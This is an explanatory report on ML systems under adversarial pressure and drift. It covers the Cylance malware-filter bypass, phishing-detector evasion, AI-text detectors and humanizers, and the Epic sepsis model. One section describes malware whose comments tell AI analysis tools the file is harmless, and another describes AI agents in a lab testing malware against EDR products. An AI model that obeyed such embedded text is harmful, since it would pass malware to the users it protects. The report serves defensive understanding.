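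Skylight published its findings before Cylance could fix the problem, though it withheld some details. Cylance disputed the researchers' description of a "universal bypass", saying the technique defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. Within three days, it released a patch that added tampering checks to the parser, enabled the model to detect when certain features had too much influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

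Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this prediction on the success of attacks against image classifiers, not on tests of the patched product, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

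In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris describe the idea as a rediscovery of a 2005 attack in which spammers added "good words" to their messages. They also explain that Cylance could not rely on secrecy, because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone can get a copy of the product and study it.

### Malware with a message for the AI analyst

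Some security tools now extract the text from a suspicious file and send it to a language model, which gives a verdict or answers an analyst's questions. Malware authors have responded by adding text addressed to the model. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, as were the printed signs that misled experimental driving models.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples of such malware that Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code that does this, and the comment has no effect when the script runs.

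Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. These scripts weren't versions of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such technique to a named security-testing instructor. The technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

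Talos found the 84 samples by searching for text of this kind, so the count doesn't measure what share of malware contains it. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a poor success rate for an attacker who needs a particular file to get through, but the text takes almost no effort to add.

It also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the message must be in plain text for a language model to read it, and an ordinary search can then find it. A message telling an AI tool to skip a program is suspicious in itself, since developers of harmless software have little reason to include one. Fetterman recommends still using language models in the analysis, but building the tools to treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

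### How real attackers evade filters

Neither Skylight's bypass nor FRUITSHELL's comment required computing a gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is typical and that researchers study the wrong attacks. The team, which included employees of Meta and Norton, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems.

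The team examined a security company's commercial phishing detector to see what attackers do in practice. The detector uses several image classifiers to check the logos, forms and general appearance of web pages, and sends pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. The team limited its search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and looked through about 4,600 screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

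The phishers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several of these changes. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

The sample can't show how often attackers get past the detector, because it includes only pages that had been flagged as uncertain. The researchers never saw the pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which would include any fully successful attack. They also admit that a screenshot rarely reveals whether someone calculated a change or guessed it. The study is good evidence that simple tricks confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

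A malware contest in 2020 supports the claim that simple methods can be enough to evade detectors. Each competing detector had to catch at least 90% of malware and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files on a hidden test set. Contestants in the attack phase then received 50 malicious programs, which they could alter in any way that kept them working. The winning detector was protected against attackers who probed it with repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the altered malware. But the winning attackers used a simple, known technique to get all their samples past every detector. The 77% was an average over attackers of very different skill, so a company could not expect the same rate against the best of them.

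Security companies also have practical reasons to doubt laboratory attacks. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, said that finding an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied malware without an obvious common mark, which an attacker also needs. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

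The researcher Battista Biggio replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus system, and had wanted to show that models which classify files from their raw bytes were much less secure than people thought. Both positions can be right, because defenders can block a mark that appears in thousands of files, but an attacker who sends one file to one company may not use the method often enough to be noticed.

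### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris reach a similar conclusion from the defender's side. They argue that most organisations don't currently need models built to resist adversarial examples, because attacks are rare and robust models are less accurate and more expensive to train. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is better when

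z < A · p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are adversarial, a robust replacement can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. That leaves very little room for the accuracy usually lost through robust training. The case for robust training is weaker still because Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing.

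The result changes a lot if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error, as it often does. Suppose it costs k times as much. The same assumptions then give

z < k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

The robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy and still be the better choice when k = 10, and about 48 points when k = 100. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, so the recommendation depends on a ratio that many companies have never measured. The formula also favors robust models too much. For example, Mądry's adversarially trained network classified far fewer attacked images correctly than ordinary images.

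Raff and colleagues also point out that attackers usually have easier options. Malware authors can buy tools that obscure a file's contents, and an intruder who has stolen the details of a company's model can probably do more harm in other ways. According to Help Net Security, malware appears in under a fifth of attempted breaches, so a perfect malware filter would not stop most of them.

Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They recommend robust models for some governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models, and expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive as companies fix other weaknesses. They also list the Cylance bypass as a case where robust methods were among the few workable remedies, because attackers could examine the product on their own computers. Their argument therefore supports making the model robust in antivirus software sold to the public.

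### Unrecorded evasions and cheaper attacks

One objection to this view is that successful evasions go unrecorded. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six, but people can report only the failures they notice. Victims notice ransomware when it demands payment, but they may never find a program that quietly copies passwords. Even a company that finds such a program may not learn how it got past the filter.

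A company could estimate how many malicious files evade its filter by having analysts examine a random sample of the files it passed. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for any model. If analysts check 3,000 files and find no malware, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the passed files are malicious. If the filter passes a million files a month, up to 1,000 of them could still be malicious. Confirming a verdict on one file can take an analyst from hours to weeks. At four hours each, 3,000 files would take one person about six years.

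The objection is therefore correct that a lack of reports doesn't prove sophisticated attacks are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. Attackers have little reason to use more sophisticated methods as long as simple ones work.

Automation could change that calculation by reducing the effort that the better methods require. In a 2021 phishing contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 won, but its two members finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the person in third place finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see what others achieved, so the dates overstate their work. The fourth team sent many more queries, but had automated them and probably needed little human effort. A defender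 who judged effort by the number of queries would have ranked its attack as the most laborious.

By 2026 criminals were automating more of the work. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos linked the laboratory to an active ransomware group. Its owner used several AI agents to read published security research, set up test machines, run experiments and report the results. In 2022 Berlin had called this engineering work the expensive part of an attack.

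The article gives no success rate against any of the three products, so it shows that attackers are trying to automate evasion but not how well it works. Sophos began its investigation after a computer in a customer's network triggered alerts about malicious files from a testing directory, so at least some of the malware was detected. The agents took their ideas from published research instead of using gradients to search for weaknesses. Automation may therefore make simple attacks easier and more varied before it makes laboratory methods common.

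Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples (3%) had reached computers in actual use. But some of the others may never have been sent, for instance because they were experiments. To show that AI hadn't raised the success rate, Unit 42 would also need the corresponding share for similar malware made without AI. Still, because so few of the samples reached computers, a count of AI-made malware would greatly exaggerate the number of actual infections.

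### When malware changes by itself

A filter can also get worse without anyone trying to fool its model. Malware authors write new programs for new versions of an operating system, add functions and copy one another's code, so their files look less like the filter's training data. Security researchers call this concept drift, a form of distribution shift.

In the phishing study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked through roughly 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about. About 4,500 of them, or 98%, had nothing in common with adversarial examples. They differed from the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background. This suggests indirectly that such differences can be much more common than deliberate evasion, but the 98% doesn't apply to all the detector's errors because the sample included only pages it was uncertain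 about.

Drift makes many published test scores too high. Researchers often mix samples from several years and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. The classifier may then train on a program from December and be tested on a close relative from March of the same year, whereas a deployed filter can only train on malware that already exists.

*TESSERACT* (2018), a study of Android malware classifiers, avoids this by training only on older apps and testing on newer ones, period by period. It also corrects for test sets with an unrealistic share of malware, which distort precision in the same way as a wrong base rate. The study found that these two errors hide how classifiers really perform. It summarises performance over time with a measure called AUT, the area under the curve of a score plotted against time. For scores s₁ to s_N in N successive periods,

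AUT = [ (s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (s_{N−1} + s_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

Suppose a classifier scores 0.95 on a random split, but 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 in the four quarters after training. Its AUT is 0.775. A second classifier that scores 0.775 in every quarter has the same AUT, but by the end of the year it would work better for a company that retrains annually. The study therefore proposed looking at the slope of the decline as well.

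Retraining on recent samples helps, but it needs a steady supply of correct labels. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. It lets researchers compare classifiers over a period they choose, such as the next three months. Such a test still measures performance only on malware that has already appeared. If attackers change their methods after the last test period, a classifier's score in the next quarter can be lower than any in the test.

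## Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers, editors and employers use AI-text detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote something. As with malware filters, some people try to evade these detectors, and the text they must recognise also changes for other reasons. A security analyst can run a suspicious file and watch what it does, but nothing in an essay proves who wrote it. The University of Kentucky notes in its guidance that a plagiarism checker can show the matching source, while an AI detector gives only a number, which the university calls sophisticated guesswork. A student who is wrongly flagged therefore has little evidence to dispute.

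### Likelihood statistics

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually a likely one. A likelihood detector runs a language model over a finished text and checks how probable each word was. If p(wᵢ) is the probability of word i given the words before it, the average surprise of a text of n words is

surprise = −(1/n) · [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)]

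Perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found in *Detecting the Machine* that text from modern language models has systematically lower perplexity than human text. Detectors based on this difference had an AUROC of about 0.91 on their two collections of answers to questions.

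Perplexity alone is a crude measure, because it also depends on the subject and on how well the scoring model knows it. DetectGPT, published in 2023, compares a text x with slightly altered versions x̃ of itself:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A language model's text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, and d, the average drop, is large. Changes to human text lower its probability less on average. Fast-DetectGPT, a later version of DetectGPT, computes much the same quantity in a single pass, without scoring dozens of altered copies.

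Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the text's surprise under one model by the average surprise, under the same model, of the other model's predictions at each point in the text. This corrects for unusual subjects, where even machine-written text contains improbable words. If the text's surprise is 2.4 and the expected surprise is 3.0, the score is 0.8, which suggests a machine wrote it. A person writing on the same subject might produce text with a surprise of 3.3 and a score of 1.1.

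Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies within a text. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both predictability and its variation. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* describes a related signal, "burstiness", as a measure of how consistent sentence length and structure are. People tend to mix long and short sentences more than early versions of ChatGPT did.

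Detectors such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT assume that human text is less predictable than machine text, which isn't always true. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had language models rewrite passages from US federal agencies in stiff, wordy prose. On rewrites by 2026 models, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 respectively, so they usually scored the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. Official prose may be so formulaic that a language model can easily predict it.

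### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to distinguish human text from AI text using labelled examples. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) explains that developers usually collect human text from before 2022 and have a language model rewrite it. The human and AI texts then have the same content, so the classifier has to learn differences in style. The company Pangram trained its detector on millions of texts in this way.

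OpenAI released an early classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Faitel's *More Human Than Human* reports OpenAI's test results, in which the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, if a model had written half the essays a teacher checked, 74% of the flags would have been correct, but if it had written a tenth of them, only 24% would have been.

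Classifiers have improved a lot since then, at least on familiar text. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, which all reached AUROCs of at least 0.994 on test data from the same collection as their training data. All five did worse on the other collection. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that both trained and training-free detectors were brittle when the text came from a new model or had been given simple changes of style.

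### Commercial detectors and the policy cap

The best evidence for commercial detectors comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, reviews and novels, and had four language models write a matching passage for each. They tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, a RoBERTa network trained on GPT-2 text. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" designed to rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human.

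In the table, the first two columns of results use a score threshold of 0.5. The ranges cover the four language models.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | Almost none if long, slightly more if short |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | Around 50% or more in most genres |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | About 5% if long, up to 21% if short |
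| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | High throughout |

RoBERTa missed little AI text only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai's results show how much the threshold can matter. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in every genre, so it ranked passages well, but many AI passages scored below 0.5, and it missed 37.3% of those by Claude Opus 4. With a threshold of 0.0032 on novels, it missed only 0.2% of Opus 4's passages and flagged 0.25% of the human-written ones.

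A score of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions instead set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate they will accept. For a cap α, the operator chooses the threshold τ that catches the most AI text while keeping FPR(τ) ≤ α. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The other two commercial detectors did poorly under the strictest cap, 0.01%, but much better under a cap of 1%.

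The study included too few human passages to verify the strictest cap, 0.01%. That rate amounts to a fifth of a passage in 1,992, so a detector could meet the cap only by flagging no human passages. A detector that did so could still plausibly have a true rate of up to 0.15%. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, which favours the detectors. About half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays.

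Even a strict cap on the false-positive rate leaves some risk for a student who submits many essays. At a rate of 0.5%, a student who submits 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector could repeatedly flag a student whose ordinary style resembles a language model's, while never flagging most students.

Short texts are harder to classify. Among human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% as AI-generated and GPTZero 3.3%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages, which is sensible given how little text there is to judge.

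### Text disguised from a particular detector

StealthGPT was an existing tool, so the test showed how well the detectors handled one known method. Pangram's developers had prepared for such tools. In *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), they studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and described training a detector on altered text to withstand them. An adaptive attack is a harder test.

Ren and colleagues, from Cornell Tech and MIT, tested Pangram on abstracts of scientific papers. An AI agent searched for rewriting instructions that would get text past the detector, using only the detector's outputs. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI text caught and the share of human text passed, was 63.5%. Since (27 + 100)/2 = 63.5, this implies that it passed practically all the human abstracts.

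The two studies are compatible because Pangram resisted a general-purpose humanizer but failed against rewriting designed to defeat it. Many image defences similarly stopped existing attacks but not adaptive ones. The agent worked only on abstracts, so the 27% may not apply to other kinds of writing. Ren and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Pangram caught 3% of the output from language models fine-tuned on the style of individual authors.

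Prompting alone, without fine-tuning, can lower the detection rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave three leading language models five passages by each of 99 authors and asked each model for a new passage in each author's style. Of the resulting 297 passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, compared with at most 0.7% of text written from a simple prompt. In scientific writing, the miss rates were 24% to 29%. These figures may be a little high in practice, because Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss, and a teacher might treat it as a warning.

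Commercial humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. Wang and colleagues used results from a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability that the text was human ranged from 0.13 for the least successful tool to 0.96 for the most successful. Ten of the 11 also changed or dropped a number or a name in at least 20% of the documents checked, so a student who uses one may hand in an essay with new factual errors.

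Some companies profit both from detecting AI-written text and from helping users produce or disguise it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that Grammarly offers teachers a tool for checking authorship and users a function for humanizing text. GPTZero, a detector, can also write a complete paper with citations.

### A detector that keeps learning

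Ren and colleagues argue that a fixed detector is at a disadvantage because people trying to evade it can adjust their text after it has been built. They propose test-time adaptation, in which the detector retrains on the texts that people submit to it, without knowing who wrote them. One version trains a classifier to flag as many submissions as possible while still passing a set of texts known to be human. Human submissions should pass because they resemble the known human texts, but AI submissions share patterns that those texts lack, so the classifier can learn to flag them.

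This version caught 93.3% of the text on which Pangram's detection rate had fallen to 27%. The team then repeated the contest, with the agent looking for new instructions each time. In the last round, the adaptive detector caught 99% of the AI text, while an ordinary classifier caught 49.2%.

The comparison with Pangram leaves out false positives. In the last round, the adaptive detector caught 99% of AI text, but its balanced accuracy was 94.4%, which means it wrongly flagged about 10% of human text. It also classified single sentences, while Pangram classified whole abstracts. That false positive rate is too high for judging individual students, and Ren and colleagues applied their detector to texts of unknown origin only to estimate how much AI writing a whole collection contained.

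Adaptation also requires a batch of submissions with something in common, such as coming from the same few language models. A publisher that receives thousands of manuscripts may have enough of these, but a teacher with 25 essays may not, particularly if each student who cheated used a different tool.

### New models and changing human writing

Detectors can lose accuracy even when nobody tries to disguise the text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite abstracts in the ordinary way, and Pangram identified only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted. Its maker had reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, but suggested that text length or their choice of prompt and data might be responsible. Pangram's performance on the abstracts improved considerably after an update in May.

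A company can retrain its detector for a new language model by generating enough text from that model. Changes in human writing are harder to track, because anything written since 2022 may contain AI text. To estimate how such changes affect detection, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all from before language models were widely used. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A simpler method, which uses word frequencies to estimate the share of AI text in a collection, gave an estimate of 15.1% for sentences from 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

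Many studies of how widely people write with AI have used the word-frequency method, so drift could have inflated some published estimates. When Ren's team applied classifiers trained on 2020 data to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the ordinary ones estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive one. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive classifier's. A large, well-maintained training set may therefore be enough to limit the problem for now.

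Zewe, writing for MIT News, quotes Raghavan's doubt about the longer term: "It isn't entirely clear if this will be a solvable problem."

### Human drafts rewritten by a model

Most tests of detectors compare human-written text with text written by a language model. Many people now combine the two, for example by asking a language model to improve the wording of a draft they wrote. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a test for this case from 1,800 human texts. For each one, four small open language models wrote a new text on the same subject, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the unaltered human texts.

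| Detector | Model's own text flagged | Model's text flagged after the model rewrote it | Human text flagged after the model rewrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Whether flagging 15.1% of the rewritten drafts is a bad result depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. If a teacher forbids all use of AI, every rewritten draft breaks the rule, and Binoculars misses 84.9% of the violations. If the teacher forbids AI-generated content but allows help with wording, none of these drafts breaks the rule, and the 15.1% that Binoculars flags are false positives.

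If students may have a language model polish their own drafts, the advertised false-positive rate of 1% is badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 students did this and the other 80 used no AI. Fast-DetectGPT would flag about six of the 20 and one of the 80, so nearly all the false accusations would fall on students who used AI as permitted.

Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict policy cap for schools, partly so that students can use tools such as Grammarly without being flagged. This helps because a higher threshold flags fewer texts of every kind. But the detector gives only one score, and no threshold can separate students who asked a language model for better wording from those who asked it for the ideas. Perrone and Romano also caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the content, because the language models changed human drafts and their own texts by different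 amounts.

### Altering the human text too

Researchers who test a detector's robustness usually alter the AI text and compare it with untouched human text. People also edit, reformat and correct their own writing, so Shill and Nandi altered both kinds of text in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026). They tested nine detectors on two collections and set each threshold to flag 1% of the unaltered human documents.

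Invisible characters take up no space on the page but change what a detector reads. When Shill and Nandi added them only to the AI text, the AUROC of a simple likelihood detector rose from 0.752 to an apparently near-perfect 0.996. When they added them to the human text as well, the AUROC fell to 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents because it was mostly responding to the characters.

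Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC on clean text with a larger pair of scoring models than with a smaller model. But with the larger pair, it flagged 99.9% of the human documents that contained invisible characters as AI-written, compared with 2% with the smaller model. A simple fix, deleting the characters before the detector reads the text, restored all nine detectors to their original performance.

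Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on AI text that DIPPER, an older paraphrasing program, had rewritten once. The rewriting raised the AUROC of five detectors, so by that measure it made AI text easier for them to detect, but all nine caught less of it at their original thresholds. For Binoculars, the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of AI documents caught fell from 74% to 68%.

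Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC while reducing the number of AI documents it catches at a strict threshold, because the paraphraser adds its own patterns to the text and makes the scores of AI documents more alike. Fewer AI documents then score below typical human ones, which raises the AUROC, but fewer also score high enough to cross the threshold. A school that punishes students whose work is flagged cares about that threshold, so the paraphrased text was harder for it to detect.

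Replacing words with synonyms did more damage, and cleaning the text can't undo it. It reduced the share of AI documents that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, but had little effect on the two trained classifiers. On 50-word texts, RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser, caught 74% of AI documents instead of 24%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran essays by Chinese learners of English through seven detectors. According to Faitel, the detectors' average false-positive rate on these essays was 61.3%, while they classified essays by native speakers almost perfectly. 97.8% of the learners' essays were flagged by at least one detector. This is probably because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which a likelihood detector can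 easily predict. The University of Kentucky gives the same explanation for why some writers are falsely flagged more than others.

It isn't clear whether current detectors repeat this error. Their overall false-positive rates are much lower. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. But The Decoder's account breaks these results down by genre, not by the writers' first language, and Jabarian and Imas didn't test non-native writers separately. A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If non-native writers produce 5% of the human-written texts and a detector flags 10% of those and no others, its overall false-positive rate is only 0.5%.

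Results also vary greatly between detectors. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports results on ten articles published between 2020 and 2022. Pangram and Grammarly classified all ten as human, while Sidekicker rated every one as mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are enough to show that Sidekicker is useless for identifying human writing, but too few to show that the other two are reliable. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of human texts would still classify all ten correctly about 6% of the time.

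Researchers disagree on whether schools should use detectors. Patrick Traynor and colleagues call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" in a security paper described by the University of Florida (2026). Jabarian and Imas are more favourable, at least towards Pangram, but recommend regular public audits because they expect detectors, language models and humanizers to keep changing.

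The University of Kentucky warns its teachers not to treat a detector's score as fact. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. It calculated that even at the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the year before.

Courts have also considered evidence other than detector results. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student asked a federal court to order the school to withdraw his punishment for using AI in a history project. The court refused to do so while the case continued. Turnitin had flagged the work, and the teacher had also found that the student spent far less time in the document than his classmates and cited books that didn't exist.

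A document's editing history can also support an honest student, since it shows the essay taking shape. But it is becoming weaker evidence. Constantin describes "autotypers", programs that type a finished text into a document over several hours, with fake typing errors and corrections.

### A limit on every detector

These results concern particular detectors and do not rule out better ones. In 2023 Vinu Sadasivan, Soheil Feizi and colleagues at the University of Maryland proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

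A detector's flags pick out a set of texts, and its true-positive and false-positive rates are the two sources' probabilities for that set. The rates can't differ by more than TV, so

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

at every threshold. On a plot of TPR against FPR, this rule excludes a triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 minus the area of that triangle:

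AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.5, the AUROC can't exceed 0.875. By the first inequality, even the best possible detector would then catch at most 51% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at most 11% if TV fell to 0.1. Sadasivan's team argued that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and that paraphrasing can reduce it further. The University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* reports Feizi's conclusion that no available detector was reliable enough in practice.

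Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that TV depends on how much text the detector is given. For example, if 60% of a language model's sentences have some feature that only 40% of human sentences have, TV for one sentence is 0.2 and the AUROC is at most 0.68. With 25 independent sentences, TV rises to 0.69 and the limit to 0.95. With 100, the limit is 0.999. If the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows.

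The amount of text needed rises steeply as the sources become more alike. If rewriting reduced the difference to 51% against 49%, the detector would need about 2,600 sentences to do as well as it did with 25, and few students hand in that much. Sentences in an essay also depend on one another, so each new one adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. The reply is more useful for a social-media account with thousands of posts than for a single piece of homework.

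A detector's measured accuracy gives a lower bound on TV in a particular case. Ren and colleagues give a related limit: balanced accuracy is at most (1 + TV)/2. A balanced accuracy of 94.4% therefore means that TV is at least 0.89, apart from sampling error. Their adaptive detector reached that accuracy on sentences that the agent had rewritten to evade detection, while the ordinary classifier reached 69.3%. The rewritten text still differed clearly from human text, but the ordinary classifier hadn't learned the difference. Current evasion results are therefore not evidence that detection has reached its theoretical limit.

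Neither the limit nor the reply establishes how large TV will be for future language models or for text that imitates a particular author. Both also treat human writing as a single source. A detector could meet a 1% cap on false positives across all writers and still flag a large share of essays by students writing in their second language.

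## The Epic sepsis alert and its risk scores

Patients don't try to evade a hospital's warning system, so its errors show how a model's scores can mislead without an adversary. In sepsis, the body reacts to an infection with severe inflammation that damages its organs. The condition affects 1.7 million adults in the United States each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Doctors can miss it early on because its common signs, such as fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count, also occur in other conditions.

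Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A tool that warned doctors a few hours earlier could therefore save many lives.

### From hospital records to an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the patient-records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. In 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

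Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the original version as a penalised logistic regression. It gets a patient's risk p from a weighted sum of the items xᵢ in the record, with weights wᵢ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

"Penalised" means that training discouraged large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. Epic developed the model on pooled records from three health care organisations. Its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, which later proved important.

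The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic described the output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which leaves it unclear whether a score of 30 means a 30% risk. Staff receive an alert the first time a patient's score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

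### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents and data it reported with other health systems gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

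The table shows the results at Michigan's threshold of 6. Some of the counts follow by subtraction from the published ones.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its alerts also gave staff little information. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before taking the score into account, 12.1% with an alert and 5.4% without one.

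An alert is most useful when doctors haven't yet acted. Wong and colleagues found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Those 183 were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, though a passage quoted by Fierce Healthcare makes them sound like 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed.

The team also compared the predicted risks with the actual frequency of sepsis on calibration plots, and concluded that calibration was poor as well.

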